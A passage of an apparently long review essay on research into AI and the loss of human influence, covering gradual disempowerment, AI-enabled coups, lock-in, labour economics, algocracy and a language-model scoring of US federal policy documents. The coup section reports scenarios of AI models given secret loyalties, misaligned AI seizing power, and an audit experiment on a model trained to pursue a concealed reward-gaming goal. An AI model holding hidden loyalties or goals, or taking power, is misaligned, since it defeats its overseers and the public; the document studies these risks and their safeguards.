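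However, the study does not measure the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues described. By its definition, even a prisoner who understands the situation and acts on sincere values can be empowered. A whole population could therefore be well informed and act on sincere values but have no say over its economy or government. Sharma and colleagues make this distinction and describe gradual disempowerment as more permanent and structural. They suggest one link between the two. Teams of people and AI may outcompete people who work alone. If the people in those teams defer too much, important work may stop reflecting human values even before AI replaces anyone.

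A smaller workplace survey, *I started with a workplace question*, found signs that employees approve AI output after a brief check, defer to it and have difficulty working without it. Daily users reported the strongest effects. The answers are self-reported, and people who already found their tasks difficult may have chosen to use AI more often. The survey also covers skill and confidence rather than bargaining power, which depends on whether the employer still needs the employee.

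RAND has done the most relevant work of any policy institute. Moon and Boudreaux use social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions, to define what an institution would have to measure. A coalition is "decisive" if it can determine the outcome when all its members agree, and "minimal" if it stops being decisive when anyone leaves. They propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how small the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

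A hypothetical committee of five that decides by majority illustrates this. Any three members can carry a decision, so there are ten minimal decisive coalitions. If AI systems take two of the seats, one coalition is entirely human, six have two humans and one AI, and three have one human and two AIs, so every decision still needs at least one human vote. If an AI system takes a third seat, the three AI members form a coalition with no humans and can outvote the two remaining people. This third replacement removes the human veto, although it looks the same as the first two on a staff list.

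Moon and Boudreaux also include cases where AI decides which options reach the people who vote. The five human members of a committee may keep every seat and still have little control if an AI system prepares both proposals they vote on. Counting seats would miss this. Most real institutions also have less clear rules than a committee, and an economy has no list of voters. The method is therefore easiest to apply to parliaments, boards and military commands, and hardest for markets and culture.

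Their report does take up the argument that humans could lose influence gradually, but it came more than a year after the technical researchers' paper and mainly offers ways to measure the problem rather than evidence of its size. Duvenaud has described plans for a Gradual Disempowerment Index that would track how much agency people are losing over time. Until researchers collect such data, they can show that some people rely heavily on AI, but not that humanity as a whole is losing control of its institutions.

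Work on remedies has advanced even less. Kulveit and colleagues suggested taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight and developing AI delegates to represent people's interests, but they stressed that nobody had a concrete, plausible plan. Sahoo proposed protected budgets for prevention and deliberately slow human deliberation on major decisions. Moon and Boudreaux recommended minimum levels of human participation in areas such as democratic government, military operations and critical infrastructure. A minimum based on legitimacy and the ability to reverse course could remain in force however reliable the machines became, unlike the restrictions on automation that Bernardi and colleagues proposed.

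Such a rule would be hard to keep if rivals abandoned it, and a required human signature can become a formality. Moon and Boudreaux also want organisations to check whether they could return decisions to people. This would be easier to try on a small scale, much as hospitals already rehearse treating patients when their computers are down.

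## Research on AI-enabled concentration of power

Some critics of the gradual disempowerment hypothesis thought AI was more likely to give a few people extreme power than to leave everyone powerless. Since 2025, a small group of researchers has studied this concentration of power directly. It belongs to the influence strand because everyone outside the powerful few would lose their say in decisions. It could result from a deliberate seizure of power or from unplanned economic changes, and safeguards against a seizure may do little about the economic changes.

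### Seizing power without many helpers

The main work on deliberate seizure of power is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, from the research organisation Forethought. They argue that anyone taking over a state needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the ministries running, and any of these people can refuse or warn others. If AI systems did this work and obeyed one leader, that check would disappear. Dafoe had made a similar point about autonomous weapons in 2018. *AI-Enabled Coups* extends it to government offices and AI companies, and sets out what could prevent a takeover.

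Needing many helpers can be a strong check on a plotter. Suppose, for illustration, that each helper has a 1 per cent chance of exposing the plot, independently of the others. With 1,000 helpers, the chance that nobody exposes it is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. With 20 helpers, it is 82 per cent. Real helpers' decisions are not independent, because plotters choose people they trust and soldiers watch what other soldiers do.

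Some coups have needed very few people. *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar's guide to the problem for 80,000 Hours, notes that 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967 and that ten soldiers carried out Ghana's 1981 coup. Forces this small can win if the rest of the army stands aside, for example because it fears bloodshed or believes the plotters have already won. So a plotter may need few active helpers, but always needs a great many people not to resist. In a mature democracy, where coups almost never happen, AI might matter most by replacing the people who would have resisted.

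A head of state could have military and government systems trained to obey him rather than the law. An executive at an AI company could give its models a hidden loyalty, which would pass to later models and enter government when officials bought the models. Or one group could have sole access to systems so capable that nobody else could match the group's planning or defend against its hacking.

Armed forces usually buy new technology slowly. In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar said this made her more worried, because a slow bureaucracy that suddenly had to hurry would have no habit of careful vetting. She added that if one supplier were far ahead, its own systems might be the only ones able to check its products. The evidence on hidden loyalties is more limited. Researchers have trained models with concealed objectives, but according to 80,000 Hours these are still very basic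 and easy to detect.

In the online discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups*, one participant pointed out that people plotting a coup would have to trust AI to seize power for them and could not easily use other people to control it. A human coup could therefore give misaligned AI an easy opportunity to take power for itself.

### Safeguards and whom they strengthen

Davidson and colleagues proposed rules against using AI to seize power, technical measures to enforce those rules, and ways to spread control over the most capable systems. Developers would train models to refuse to help with a coup. Auditors would look for hidden loyalties, and better computer security would stop insiders from tampering with training. Several institutions would oversee the most capable systems and have access to them, so that no single executive or official could use them unchecked. In *Law-Following AI*, Cullen O'Keefe,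 the lead author of the Windfall Clause, and colleagues similarly argued that designers should build AI agents to refuse illegal orders, which would preserve part of the check that human officials now provide.

Some of these measures take power from one potential usurper and give it to another. Hadshar gave the example of audits for hidden loyalties, which make it harder for a company to stage a coup but also stop a well-meaning company from secretly keeping a way to disable systems that a government is abusing. Officials could also misuse government oversight of AI companies. She thought the framers of the US Constitution must have faced a similar problem, because each new check on power seemed to need a check of its own.

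Concentration might reduce some other dangers. A sole developer would face no competitive pressure to skip safety work, and a single dominant state would have no rival great power to fight. 80,000 Hours replies that regulation and international agreements could also reduce these risks, and that the struggle to become the sole power might be more dangerous than the current race. Hadshar and Will MacAskill, a colleague at Forethought, favour an arrangement modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that ran the first global satellite network. An international body would govern advanced AI but contract the work out to several private companies, so that each could still check the others. Hadshar accepts that this would fail if one company's AI improved so fast that the rest could not keep up.

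Research on coups can do harm by inspiring someone to attempt one or by making officials suspect each other. Hadshar therefore advises authors to keep public work abstract. If researchers follow this advice, published papers will understate how much work exists, and outsiders will find the scenarios harder to criticise.

### Concentration that nobody plans

Power can also concentrate while everyone obeys the law. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), another Forethought paper, lists economic concentration and military power grabs as separate mechanisms. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) explains economic concentration by describing how data and computing power reinforce an early lead. A company with a better model attracts more customers and can use their data and money to build the next one. If people eventually need AI to take part in ordinary life, the few companies that supply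 it will have power over them that no voter or legislature granted.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* cites an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88 per cent of businesses' use of language models through direct software connections in 2025. US competition authorities measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share and adding the results, and call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Three firms with a combined share of 88 per cent score at least 2,581, although usage is not quite the same as sales. The paper warns that one supplier's failure could disrupt many companies at once. The estimate does not fully support the stronger claim in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that AI's advantages "systematically eliminate competition over time", because a customer who dislikes one of the three suppliers can still switch to another.

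Faster growth could turn a small lead into a very large one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that if growth keeps accelerating, the relative gap widens even between countries on the same path. For example, if the leader's output after *t* years is 1/(10 − *t*) and a rival follows one year behind, at 1/(11 − *t*), the leader begins 10 per cent richer. After nine years it is twice as rich, and about eleven months later it is eleven times as rich. (The formula gives infinite output at ten years, so growth would have to slow before then.) With steady exponential growth, the ratio would stay constant.

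An early lead would not be enough for a country or company to grow larger than the rest of the world combined. No country now earns more than a quarter of world income, and Walmart, the company with the largest revenue, takes in about 0.6 per cent. 80,000 Hours reasons that a country or company would first need more than half of world income, and would then have to give up gains from trade and stop its technology from spreading. Somebody would have to choose these policies, so this kind of concentration could hardly be completed without a plan, even if it began without one.

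One route can also lead to the other, since wealth buys political influence, which makes a later seizure easier. Hadshar thinks power grabs might often come at the end of a long and messy process, perhaps carried out by an organisation of people and AI that does not exist yet. If she is right, plans to protect today's US government from a coup could come too late in that process to matter, and it would be better to intervene in the slower economic changes.

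### Which kind has received more research?

Researchers who worry about extreme outcomes seem to have published similar numbers of works on power grabs and on economic dominance. The 80,000 Hours reading list includes works on power grabs such as the coup report, Alex Kastner's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* and Dave Banerjee's *Secretly Loyal AIs*. Its works on economic dominance include *The Intelligence Curse*, *Gradual Disempowerment* and Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* The list reflects what one organisation finds useful, so it is a rough guide to a small literature.

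Work on deliberate seizures of power has come closer to testing a remedy than work on economic concentration has. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to pursue a concealed goal, then asked four teams to find out what it was. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could talk to the model but not see its internal workings or training data, failed. The hidden goal was to exploit flaws in the system that scored the model's answers. That is much less sinister than loyalty to a would-be dictator, but the experiment shows that auditors can practise searching for hidden goals. Nobody has run a comparable test of a way to keep economic power spread out, and the Windfall Clause and the public wealth funds are still mostly proposals.

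Counting work from outside this group could reverse the comparison. Economists and competition authorities study market power in the AI industry, and GovAI published Vipra and Korinek's work on this in 2023. Much of this research is about prices, market entry and innovation, but a remedy for a monopoly can also protect people's political influence, even if its designers meant only to help consumers.

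80,000 Hours thinks researchers have paid least attention to a third problem, the erosion of people's ability to understand what is happening and coordinate a response. Secrecy, biased AI advisers and the speed of change could contribute. Hadshar would prioritize this problem if she had to choose one area, because people who notice a concentration of power can resist it whether or not anybody planned it.

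### A few dozen people

The only published head count for this research comes from an 80,000 Hours profile by Hadshar, first published in April 2025 and updated that December. 80,000 Hours is aware of "a few dozen people at a handful of organisations" who work to reduce the risk of extreme, AI-driven concentration of power, and even fewer who do so full time. The estimate is based on what 80,000 Hours knew about the field, not on a survey. The wording was unchanged in September 2026, and nobody appears to have published a later count.

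For comparison, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that about 600 full-time-equivalent staff worked on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical AI safety. Three dozen people would be about 3 per cent of those 1,100, and less if many of them worked on power concentration only part of the time. Funding was also scarce. As of September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of only one public round of grants in this area, worth $4 million, though it said more was available privately.

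The profile lists six organisations that have done such research or shown interest in it: Redwood Research, Apollo Research, Forethought, the Future of Life Institute, the Future of Life Foundation and the Institute for Law & AI. Redwood and Apollo are known mainly for technical safety work. The Institute for Law & AI is clearly part of AI governance research, but the profile doesn't include GovAI or CSET.

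### Making an outcome permanent

Any concentration of power would do more damage if nobody could undo it. Alfie Lamerton, founder of the start-up Formation Research, calls this "lock-in". *What is lock-in* defines lock-in risks as the probabilities that features of the world, typically harmful ones, will become stable for long periods. A dictatorship that lasts for centuries would be one example.

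Dictatorships have usually weakened when the dictator died or the successors changed course. *AGI and Lock-in*, which Finnveden, who also co-wrote the coup report, wrote with Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that advanced AI could remove this limit. Institutions run by AI could store a detailed record of a ruler's values and keep applying it, using digital error correction to prevent drift. For example, a system could keep three copies of each piece of data and trust the majority. If each copy independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong only about 3 times in a million, and regular repairs can keep errors from building up. The regime would also need AI that interpreted the record faithfully in new circumstances and could defeat every opponent, which is harder than preserving the record.

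Lamerton thinks much of technical safety and governance research neglects lock-in. He has an interest in that conclusion because he founded an organisation seeking money for the subject, but the available evidence mostly supports it. Dafoe's 2018 agenda had listed robust totalitarianism as one of four catastrophes, so governance researchers knew of the outcome, yet it did not become a workstream at GovAI. Lamerton's own project began very small. His grant request on Manifund, *Minimising Lock-In Risk*, lists £4,000 in support from September 2024 and describes a year of work that he would lead, with one more researcher if he met his funding goal. Since then MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, has listed him as working on "Structural Risk and Societal Dynamics", so the older term still has some use as a research label.

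Other researchers use "lock-in" to mean dependence on AI. In *Position: AI Lock-In Is in Progress, and We Must Be Prepared*, a 2026 conference paper, Jaeho Kim and colleagues warn that relying too much on AI erodes people's skills and leaves society vulnerable when AI systems become unavailable. They argue that safety research has focused on alignment and on regulating social effects such as unemployment, leaving this dependence underexplored. This kind of lock-in can occur without a dictator. A firm that can no longer process claims without AI has little choice but to accept its supplier's terms, especially if there are few suppliers.

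### Influence strand or misuse?

Coup research also deals with structural risk, though it can look like a return to the idea that Zwetsloot and Dafoe criticised in 2019, since a villain takes power and the remedy is to stop him. Their test for structural risk classes a single coup as misuse, because a decent leader would not stage one. As with the Uber crash, the test gives a different answer for the general level of risk. If an automated army obeys whoever commands it, a decent commander only postpones the danger until somebody else takes over. Davidson and colleagues traced this institutional weakness to the same loss of dependence on people that underlies the influence strand.

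Their remedies are closer to misuse prevention. Hadshar said audits for hidden loyalties would help a great deal against a military coup but not much against gradual disempowerment. In the earlier example of 4,000 firms that replace office workers, every AI system already obeys the law and serves its user openly, so neither audits nor law-following AI would change anything. They also wouldn't change much of a scenario she described for the United States, because most of it could happen without anyone breaking a law. In that scenario, elections continue, but parties choose candidates with the help of biased AI from large technology companies. Voters without jobs support whoever promises the best state benefits, while a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment. Greater transparency, and good AI systems for legislatures, courts and journalists, would help more because they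 give other people the means to object.

The broader research on power concentration therefore more plausibly took up the influence strand than the research on coups alone did. An earlier version of the profile, 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs*, dealt with individuals or small groups who use AI to take control. Hadshar widened the subject partly because she had come to care more about other dynamics, and partly because talk of coups seemed likely to provoke political fights. She still leans towards thinking that deliberate action by powerful people is the more worrying problem.

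Hadshar reported in *New 80k problem profile*, her December 2025 post about the update, that some experts worry mostly about deliberate power-seeking and others about people who gain power without aiming for it. She noted that people often work on safeguards that help with only one of these routes, and she did not know how much each contributes to the risk. Without knowing that, a funder cannot tell whether an audit for hidden loyalties is worth more than a rule that limits the power of AI suppliers.

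Hadshar also doubts that people who work on antitrust or inequality would design the new checks that AI workforces require. She is probably right about hidden loyalties, which few competition lawyers would know how to find. But economists and political theorists studied bargaining power, captured legislatures and dependence on a few suppliers long before anyone worried about advanced AI.

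## Economists, political theorists and AI critics outside the field

Governance researchers would have had good reason not to study the influence strand if scholars in other fields had already covered it. Labour economists, political philosophers and critics of the technology industry have written about machines that weaken people's position, and much of their work predates the term "gradual disempowerment".

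### When machines take over tasks

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo treat production as a set of tasks, such as checking an invoice or driving a lorry, and ask whether a person or a machine does each one. In *Modeling Automation* (2018), they showed that when machines replace people in more tasks, labour's share of national income always falls and wages may fall too.

In the simplest version of the model, tasks are numbered from 0 to 1, and total output *Y* depends on the output *y*(*x*) of every task *x*:

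ln *Y* = ∫₀¹ ln *y*(*x*) d*x*.

Under unit elasticity, when a task gets cheaper, firms buy just enough more of it to leave their spending on it unchanged, so every task receives the same share of spending. If machines do a fraction *I* of the tasks, their owners receive a fraction *I* of income. Workers receive the rest, 1 − *I*, which is the share of tasks that people still do.

Suppose machines go from doing 40 per cent of tasks to doing 60 per cent, so that labour's share of output falls from 60 to 40 per cent. With the same number of workers, output has to rise by half to keep the average wage the same. If output rises by only 20 per cent, the average wage falls by 20 per cent, but if output rises by 80 per cent, the wage rises by 20 per cent despite labour's smaller share.

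Acemoglu and Restrepo argued in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) that "so-so technologies" threaten wages more than brilliant ones. A self-service checkout replaces a cashier but hardly raises output, so the gain doesn't make up for the lost work.

The simple version leaves out several things that can help workers. Machines may get better at tasks they already do, or investors may build more machines. Either change raises output and wages without changing labour's share. Falling wages also give firms less reason to automate the next task. The elasticity may also differ from one. Labour keeps more of its share if the elasticity is lower, because spending shifts towards the tasks that machines haven't made cheap, and loses more if it is higher.

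Most importantly, the example leaves out new work. In the full model in *The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018), the economy also creates new tasks in which people have a comparative advantage. If such tasks came to make up a fifth of the economy and replaced tasks that machines had been doing, labour's share in the example would return to 60 per cent.

That result depends on people being the better choice for new tasks, at least at first. A sufficiently general AI system might learn a new task faster than any trainee. People could still have a comparative advantage if machines were scarce, but the wage this guarantees might not be enough to live on. The task model suits an economy in which automation is always partial. Korinek and Suh's later work on wages, described earlier, covers the case in which automation can become complete.

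The simple version also shows that labour's share of income can fall without workers losing leverage. Total output drops to zero if any one task stops. If only people can do the remaining 40 per cent of tasks, a general strike halts the whole economy, just as it would have when they did 60 per cent, and as it would at 1 per cent. In the earlier wage model, where machines could do any worker's job, leverage shrank with every machine added. Workers' leverage therefore depends on whether machines could replace them, which can't be inferred from labour's share of income.

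Economists have worked on the task model for years, and *Tasks At Work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) reviews its recent advances. This research easily passes the tests of analysing a mechanism and sustaining the work, although the mechanism concerns income.

### The Turing Trap

In *The Turing Trap*, the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) distinguished AI that imitates people, as in Alan Turing's test, from AI that lets them do things they could not do before. He argued that imitation makes workers replaceable, so they lose bargaining power with employers and in politics. If AI extends what they can do, they remain indispensable and can insist on a share of what they help to produce.

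His explanation rests on who owns knowledge. Contracts can't cover every situation, so whoever controls something a business needs has leverage when the unexpected happens. An experienced insurance assessor has this leverage because her employer can't transfer her judgement to someone else. If software captures that judgement, the employer can own and copy it. The assessor then loses income and her say in how the firm handles claims.

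Brynjolfsson accepted that a fully automated economy could distribute its wealth widely, but he shared the worry described earlier that people without bargaining power could not protect their payments. He offered free trade as a precedent. Economists had proposed opening markets and compensating the workers who lost out, but the winners gained power and went back on the compensation. The "trap" is a state in which people without power cannot improve their position.

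This is very close to the economic part of the argument that Kulveit and colleagues made three years later. Brynjolfsson did not consider human extinction or AI systems that run a state, but his 2022 essay already described the main mechanism.

He also explained why so many people fall into the trap. Researchers like to copy human abilities because they know the task is possible. Managers find it easier to swap a machine into an existing process than to redesign the process. Governments tax wages more heavily than capital. In 2021 the top US federal rate was 37 per cent on wages and 20 per cent on long-term capital gains. If two companies each use AI to make a billion dollars in profit, and one has a thousand employees while the other has none, only the first generates payroll taxes and income taxes on wages.

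Brynjolfsson wanted to remove this bias, or perhaps even reverse it by taxing wages more lightly than capital, and to pay for training. He did not want to slow the technology down. A tax change applies to every firm at once, so it counts as a remedy for a structural problem. In the earlier hypothetical case, it would change what each of the 4,000 firms saves by replacing a clerk.

Brynjolfsson's argument is weakest where it assumes that people will have something to add. He cited research from 2018 that found no occupation, out of 950, in which machine learning could do every task, but that finding describes the systems of that year. He also imagined ancient Greeks who automated all their work, from herding sheep to bloodletting. They would have had plenty of leisure, but none of the later inventions that make modern lives longer and richer. The example is a good argument for inventing new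 things, but it doesn't show that people would be needed to invent or produce them.

### What the employment data show so far

The best-known evidence on whether AI is already replacing workers comes from US payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million employees a month and found no sign of widespread job losses. From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, employment in their sample grew by about 6 per cent overall and by about 4 per cent in the 20 per cent of jobs most exposed to AI.

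Employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. The study reports this as a gap of 19 per cent, because an index of 89 is 19 per cent below one of 110. The gap was 15 per cent in the data to July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and the decline is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks.

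Whether AI caused the gap is in dispute. Iscenko and Millet (2026) called the diagnosis flawed, in response to an earlier version of the study. In EIG's *Looking for the Ladder*, a shorter account of their argument, they blamed an unusually sharp rise in interest rates. This is plausible, since many employers of young programmers depend on cheap borrowing. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found it when they controlled for each occupation's exposure to rates.

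Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses that are harder to answer. Some exposed and unexposed occupations were already diverging before ChatGPT. The gap shrinks after adjustment for education, and it is smaller in national surveys than in the payroll data. The researchers describe their results as early indicators and do not claim to have measured the effect of AI.

Most other studies find small effects or none. Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that a 2026 study by Anthropic found slower hiring of young people in exposed jobs but no higher unemployment, and that research in Denmark found no effect on earnings or hours. In a working paper highly critical of the AI industry, the economist Servaas Storm cites a survey of 6,000 firms that use generative AI in four countries, about 80 per cent of which reported no measurable effect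 on employment or productivity over three years. These findings are compatible with a real effect that so far falls mainly on people looking for their first job, but also with AI having had little to do with the slower hiring.

### Jobs are a poor measure of influence

Knowing what caused the 19 per cent gap would not establish whether anyone had lost political influence. Pensioners, as noted earlier, have a great deal of influence without having jobs. A graduate who can't find work as an accountant keeps her vote, and may become a nurse, who would be harder for an employer to replace. An older accountant may keep his job and salary but stop asking for anything because he knows that software could do most of his work. Employment figures would include the graduate's lost opportunity in accounting but show no change for the older accountant.

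Political scientists have tried to measure influence more directly. In 2014, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared 1,779 proposed changes in US policy with surveys of what people wanted. Once they allowed for the wishes of the rich and of organised interest groups, the preferences of average citizens made almost no difference to the outcome. Critics answered that rich and average Americans usually want the same things, so it is hard to tell who prevailed. Researchers could still use the method to test whether governments become less responsive to people in exposed occupations as AI takes over their tasks.

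According to Infobae, AI100, a Stanford project that reviews the state of AI every five years, cites an experiment in which people who heard that AI replaces jobs took less part in politics. If that holds outside the experiment, people could give up some of their influence before employers stop needing them. But they could still change their minds, so this loss differs from the one Kulveit and colleagues feared. The European studies that Dafoe cited in 2018 suggest that some people instead turn to the radical right.

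### Decisions that citizens cannot follow

In *The threat of algocracy*, John Danaher (2016), a legal philosopher in Ireland, asked whether government by algorithm, which he calls "algocracy", can be legitimate. He worried that officials, legislators and courts increasingly rely on systems whose workings people may be unable to follow, and he set aside the usual concerns about privacy and data protection. His argument about political influence does not depend on what happens to jobs.

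Danaher modelled his argument on David Estlund's case against epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. Estlund held that even if some people would govern better than others, the rest could reasonably refuse to accept their authority. Danaher argued that an algorithm may likewise make better decisions than an official, but citizens who cannot understand how it decides have little chance to take part or object.

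Danaher considered two responses to algocracy. People could resist it by keeping algorithms out of some public decisions, or accommodate it by getting better at understanding and working with algorithms, perhaps through technology that enhances human abilities. He thought neither was likely to succeed without endangering other things people value in collective decisions. Resistance, for example, could mean accepting worse decisions.

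*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* replies that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of people's rights or of duties owed to them. Suppose a tax office refuses a refund on the advice of a system nobody understands. On Danaher's view, the lack of understanding is already a problem, whereas on the paper's view the problem arises if, for instance, the taxpayer is denied a reason she has a right to. A good appeals process might therefore be a sufficient remedy on the paper's view but not on Danaher's.

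Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that even crude automation can cause this kind of harm. From the mid-2010s, the government automatically averaged people's incomes and used the results to claim unlawful debts from roughly 400,000 welfare recipients, who often had to prove that they owed nothing. A court challenge helped end the scheme in 2019, so citizens still had an effective way to object. Danaher worries about systems that are much harder to challenge, partly because they are usually right.

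He gives a clear mechanism for the political half of the influence strand, where GovAI has published least. He made the argument two years before Dafoe's agenda, and it doesn't depend on AI replacing anyone's labour, so people could lose their say over public decisions even in a country with full employment.

### AI Now and corporate power

The AI Now Institute, a New York research organisation founded in 2017, focuses mainly on corporate power. It published broad "landscape" reports in 2023 and June 2025, the latter being the latest as of November 2026. Brennan, Kak and West (2025) argued in *Artificial Power* that the useful question is whether OpenAI's unaccountable power is good for society, not whether ChatGPT is a good product.

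In their account, a few companies control the chips, data and specialists that large models need, and research that makes models larger strengthens those companies further. They also argue that AI gives power to whoever uses it on other people. *Artificial Power* describes AI as "predominantly used on us, not by us". Workers under automated management and migrants facing automated enforcement often cannot see how a system judged them, let alone challenge it.

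AI Now and Kulveit and colleagues both describe people losing influence, but they disagree about why. Kulveit and colleagues expect institutions to choose AI because it does the work better. AI Now thinks powerful organisations impose AI even when it works badly, and regards talk of artificial general intelligence as a myth that serves the companies. Proof that a system was accurate would therefore answer some of AI Now's complaints but speed up the process that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

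Some of AI Now's scepticism now looks too pessimistic. In June 2025 the institute wrote that no profitable uses of AI existed or were in sight, but Anthropic had positive adjusted operating income in the first half of 2026, despite a net loss. AI Now's argument about power still holds, because profitable AI companies would have more influence over governments than failing ones.

AI Now also works on remedies. It supports antitrust action, citing a US court's finding that Google held an illegal monopoly in search. In October 2026 it co-hosted a People's AI Assembly in New York, where the mayor, Zohran Mamdani, backed a major expansion of the city's moratorium on data centres. Such campaigns use a source of leverage that the labour models omit. A company that no longer needs a town's workers may still need its land, water and electricity, at least until it can build elsewhere.

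### Where the literatures meet

The two communities often distrust each other. In November 2026, AI Now's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, contrasted real safety concerns with what AI Now Institute called "unsubstantiated extinction claims". Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* criticised the *Pacing the Frontier* letter on similar grounds. It objected that the more than 1,300 signatories did not address who should own AI or how it would change work, and that their plan could make a few companies indispensable for defining the dangers. The second objection is serious for governance researchers, who often rely on those companies for information and early access to models.

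Economists and governance researchers have closer links. Brynjolfsson and colleagues sort occupations mainly by ratings from a 2024 study of which tasks language models could affect. GovAI's Sam Manning is one of that study's four authors. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* cites his later work with Tomás Aguirre on which workers could adapt to losing their jobs. Korinek works in both fields. Jai Vipra, who wrote with him on market concentration for GovAI, is one of the outside experts Brennan and colleagues list in the opening pages of *Artificial Power*.

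These links concern jobs and markets. The borrowing is harder to find on political power. Brynjolfsson cites economists such as Friedrich Hayek and Oliver Hart, as well as his own earlier work, for his argument about knowledge and power, but he cites no governance researchers.

Governance researchers can fairly object that most of this outside work was not designed for the danger that concerns them. Acemoglu and Restrepo rely on the creation of new tasks for people, Brynjolfsson relies on AI that augments workers, and AI Now doubts that AI will become generally capable. None of them explains what would keep a government responsive to its citizens if it could run the economy, the ministries and the army without them. Danaher comes closest, but he deals with how governments make decisions and says little about why they would keep listening to citizens.

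The objection shows why outside work could not replace a governance programme on human influence, but it is a poor reason for not starting one, because outside researchers had already done the hardest early steps. Brynjolfsson had explained how replaceable workers lose power, Danaher how citizens can lose it while they still have jobs, and the payroll researchers had shown how to track a change month by month. A small team could have asked at what point the economists' assumptions stop holding, and what people would need to secure before then.

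## Policy documents compared with expert ratings of risk

By 2026 governance researchers had long studied rivalry between states, and economists and philosophers had explained much of how people can lose influence. Two studies published that year help to show how much of this work reached the people who write policy in the United States. Both came from researchers in and around MIT FutureTech, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. One counts the AI risks that federal documents mention, and the other collects expert ratings of how severe the same risks are.

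In the first study, *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) checked 684 federal documents against a list of 24 risks. The documents come from CSET's archive of AI policy and include laws, bills, executive orders and agency guidance whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. One risk on the list, "competitive dynamics", covers most of the rivalry strand, since it refers to a race between developers or states that makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. Four others cover parts of the influence strand: loss of human agency, inequality and declining job quality, power centralization, and the devaluation of human effort.

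### How a language model read 684 documents

Each document received a score from 1 to 3 for each risk. A score of 1 means the document does not mention the risk. A score of 2 means it mentions the risk in no more than a few sentences, with no specific measures. A score of 3 requires explicit measures with clear procedures, which usually take at least a paragraph. The document also has to discuss the risk itself. For example, a description of how an agency works does not count as coverage of "governance failure" unless it explains how the agency might fail.

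Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, scored each of the 684 documents on 24 risks, for a total of 16,416 scores. The project had first compared several models with human experts on six documents, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best. Six documents are a small sample for checking scores on rare risks. If they had been drawn at random from the 684, there would have been an 83 per cent chance that none mentioned power centralization.

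| Risk | Documents that mention it | Share of 684 | Documents with detailed treatment | Share of 684 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 48.5% | 73 | 10.7% |
| Governance failure | 267 | 39.0% | 107 | 15.6% |
| Competitive dynamics | 251 | 36.7% | 41 | 6.0% |
| Loss of human agency | 64 | 9.4% | 16 | 2.3% |
| Inequality and job quality | 36 | 5.3% | 7 | 1.0% |
| Power centralization | 21 | 3.1% | 1 | 0.1% |
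| Devaluation of human effort | 16 | 2.3% | 0 | 0% |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1.3% | 1 | 0.1% |

The four influence risks together appear in at most 137 documents, which is a fifth of the collection and little more than half the number that mention competitive dynamics. At most 24 documents discuss any of the four in detail. Multi-agent risks, which arise when many AI systems interact, are even rarer, although Critch and Krueger placed much of structural risk in this setting in 2020.

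The figure for competitive dynamics probably overstates concern about races. Only about one in six of the 251 documents goes into detail, compared with one in four of those that mention loss of human agency. A bill to keep the United States ahead of China can also discuss rivalry at length without treating it as a danger. The scoring rules should exclude such a bill, but it is hard to distinguish from one that does treat rivalry as a danger, and a test on six documents is too small to show how consistently the model did so. National security comes up in 415 of the 684 documents, so the distinction must have been needed often.

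The figure for loss of human agency is also generous. The category covers cases where people feel disempowered, let their skills decline or hand important decisions to AI. A rule requiring officials to review automated decisions could count towards the figure, even if it did nothing for citizens' political influence.

Hung and colleagues suggest that risks such as privacy breaches get more coverage because they fit categories that regulators already use, and that coverage tends to be thin where harm is indirect or builds up slowly, where people disagree about values, or where nobody is clearly responsible. These conditions come close to describing structural risk. But no single party is responsible for a race either, and races appear in more than a third of the documents. Another likely reason is that large departments with budgets and staff already handle rivalry with other states, whereas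 no department is responsible for checking whether the government still depends on its citizens.

All documents count equally. One section of a flood-forecasting law covers a fellowship at the National Weather Service and names AI as a possible research priority, and it has the same weight as a major executive order. The documents include proposals as well as enacted laws, so the figures measure what officials and legislators wrote about, but are weak evidence of what anyone must do.

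A more serious limit for the influence strand is that CSET's archive leaves out most general laws. Antitrust, labour and election law all protect people's influence and apply to AI companies without mentioning AI. American law therefore addresses concentrated power more than the count of 21 documents suggests. The low count means that federal writers have seldom asked whether AI changes the problem, for instance by removing an employer's need for the workers whom labour law protects. The count also omits state laws, including the Californian and New York laws on frontier developers, and the laws of every other country.

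### How 272 experts rated the same risks

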